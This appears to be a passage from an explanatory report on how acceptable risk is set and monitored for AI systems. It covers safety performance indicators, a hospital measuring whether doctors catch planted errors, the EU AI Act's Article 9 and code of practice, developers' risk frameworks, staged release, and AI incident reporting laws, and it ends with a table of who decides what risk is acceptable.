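Crash reports arrive after an assumption has failed. UL 4600 therefore calls for makers to use safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even without an accident. Uber could have set a threshold for how long its operators looked away from the road, and its cabin videos would have shown operators exceeding it.

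The hospital could do this by planting 20 errors a month among its real letters. If doctors catch 95%, they will miss one a month on average. The hospital might investigate whenever they miss four or more:

| Doctors' true catch rate | Chance of an investigation each month |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2% |
| 90% | 13% |
| 80% | 59% |

The threshold causes few false alarms but is slow to reveal a small decline. At a 90% catch rate, twice as many dangerous letters would go out as the hospital's limit allows, yet most months would pass without an investigation. To detect such a decline sooner, the hospital could plant more errors or add up the results over several months.

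The hospital should also decide in advance what it will do if an alarm goes off. At 100,000 letters a year and a catch rate of 80%, about 17 dangerous letters would go out each month instead of the four the limit permits, so the one-month correction period from the example safety case for hostile users would be too long. The hospital could have a second doctor read every letter until it finds the cause, then measure the catch rate again, just as NHTSA had to check whether the 2023 Autopilot recall had worked.

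### Residual risk under the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who judges or by what standard. In practice, the provider decides first, and for many high-risk uses it also assesses its own compliance. National authorities can challenge the provider later.

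The article does require providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define beforehand. This stops a provider from choosing a limit after seeing the results, but it can still choose a lenient one. Providers must also consider the knowledge and training they can expect of the business that deploys the system. A provider that expects trained doctors to check the letters would therefore have to reconsider its risk assessment if it started selling to clinics where receptionists check them.

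The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, have separate duties. They can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice. Developers that sign its safety chapter define their own risk levels, explain why they consider a level acceptable, and leave a safety margin. If a model's risk is not acceptable, they must reduce it before releasing the model. The European Commission's AI Office can question their reasoning, but the code does not set a maximum number of deaths or amount of damage.

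### Developers' own thresholds

Most leading AI developers publish frameworks that define when a model needs stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for abilities that could contribute to severe harm. Before release, a model that reaches "High" needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. An internal group of safety advisers makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

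A threshold of this kind is not an acceptance criterion, because it tells a developer when to add safeguards but not how much risk may remain afterwards. The word "sufficiently" leaves that to the people making the decision, as do "very low" and "low" in Anthropic's risk reports. A reviewer could calculate whether a risk estimate is below the numerical threshold in the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, but not whether "low" is below a limit.

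Developers have a reason to avoid numerical risk criteria, because nobody has good statistics on AI catastrophes and a precise figure could give false confidence. That reason is much weaker for ordinary errors, such as wrong doses or mistaken payments, because a developer can count them. It could therefore set a criterion for them, as car makers do. The frameworks mostly concern catastrophes, so the hospital could not use them to decide how many wrong letters are too many.

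### Releasing in stages

A developer can also limit the harm from a wrong assumption by releasing a model to a small group first. Suppose 1,000 people use an agent for a total of 10,000 sessions without a serious incident. By the 3/*N* rule, the true rate could be as high as three in 10,000. If the developer then released the agent to everyone and they ran a million sessions a day, there could be as many as 300 serious incidents daily.

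The first group may also be unusual, because people who volunteer to test an agent are often more skilled and more curious about its mistakes than later users. The developer should therefore add the kinds of user it expects to serve, and keep each stage going long enough for users' initial caution to wear off. The developer also has to be able to go back a stage, which is possible for a hosted product but not for a model that people have already downloaded.

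### Reporting AI incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Both also require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

These laws target catastrophic risks, which California defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A death caused by a doctor signing a letter with the wrong dose would not normally count as a critical safety incident under California's law. The American car rules, by contrast, cover a crash that sends one person to hospital. An AI developer that wants comparable information about ordinary overreliance has to collect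 it itself.

### Who decides

| Setting | Who first decides what is acceptable | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | The car maker | Regulators and courts, under their own laws |
| UN Regulation 171 | The countries that agree the minimum requirements | The national authority that approves the car |
| US Level 2 systems | The car maker | NHTSA, through defect investigations and recalls |
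| Article 9 of the AI Act | The provider | National market surveillance authorities |
| EU code of practice | The model's developer | The AI Office |
| Developers' frameworks | The company's leadership | Its board |
| California and New York laws | The developer, in its published framework | The state, if the developer breaks the law's requirements |

In most of these settings, the company that profits from a release makes the first decision about its risk. This is practical because the company knows the system best. But pedestrians and patients, who may suffer most if users fail to catch an error, seldom take part. The hospital could include patients in the group that sets its limit, show them how many dangerous letters it expects each year, and ask what further checks they would want before accepting that number.
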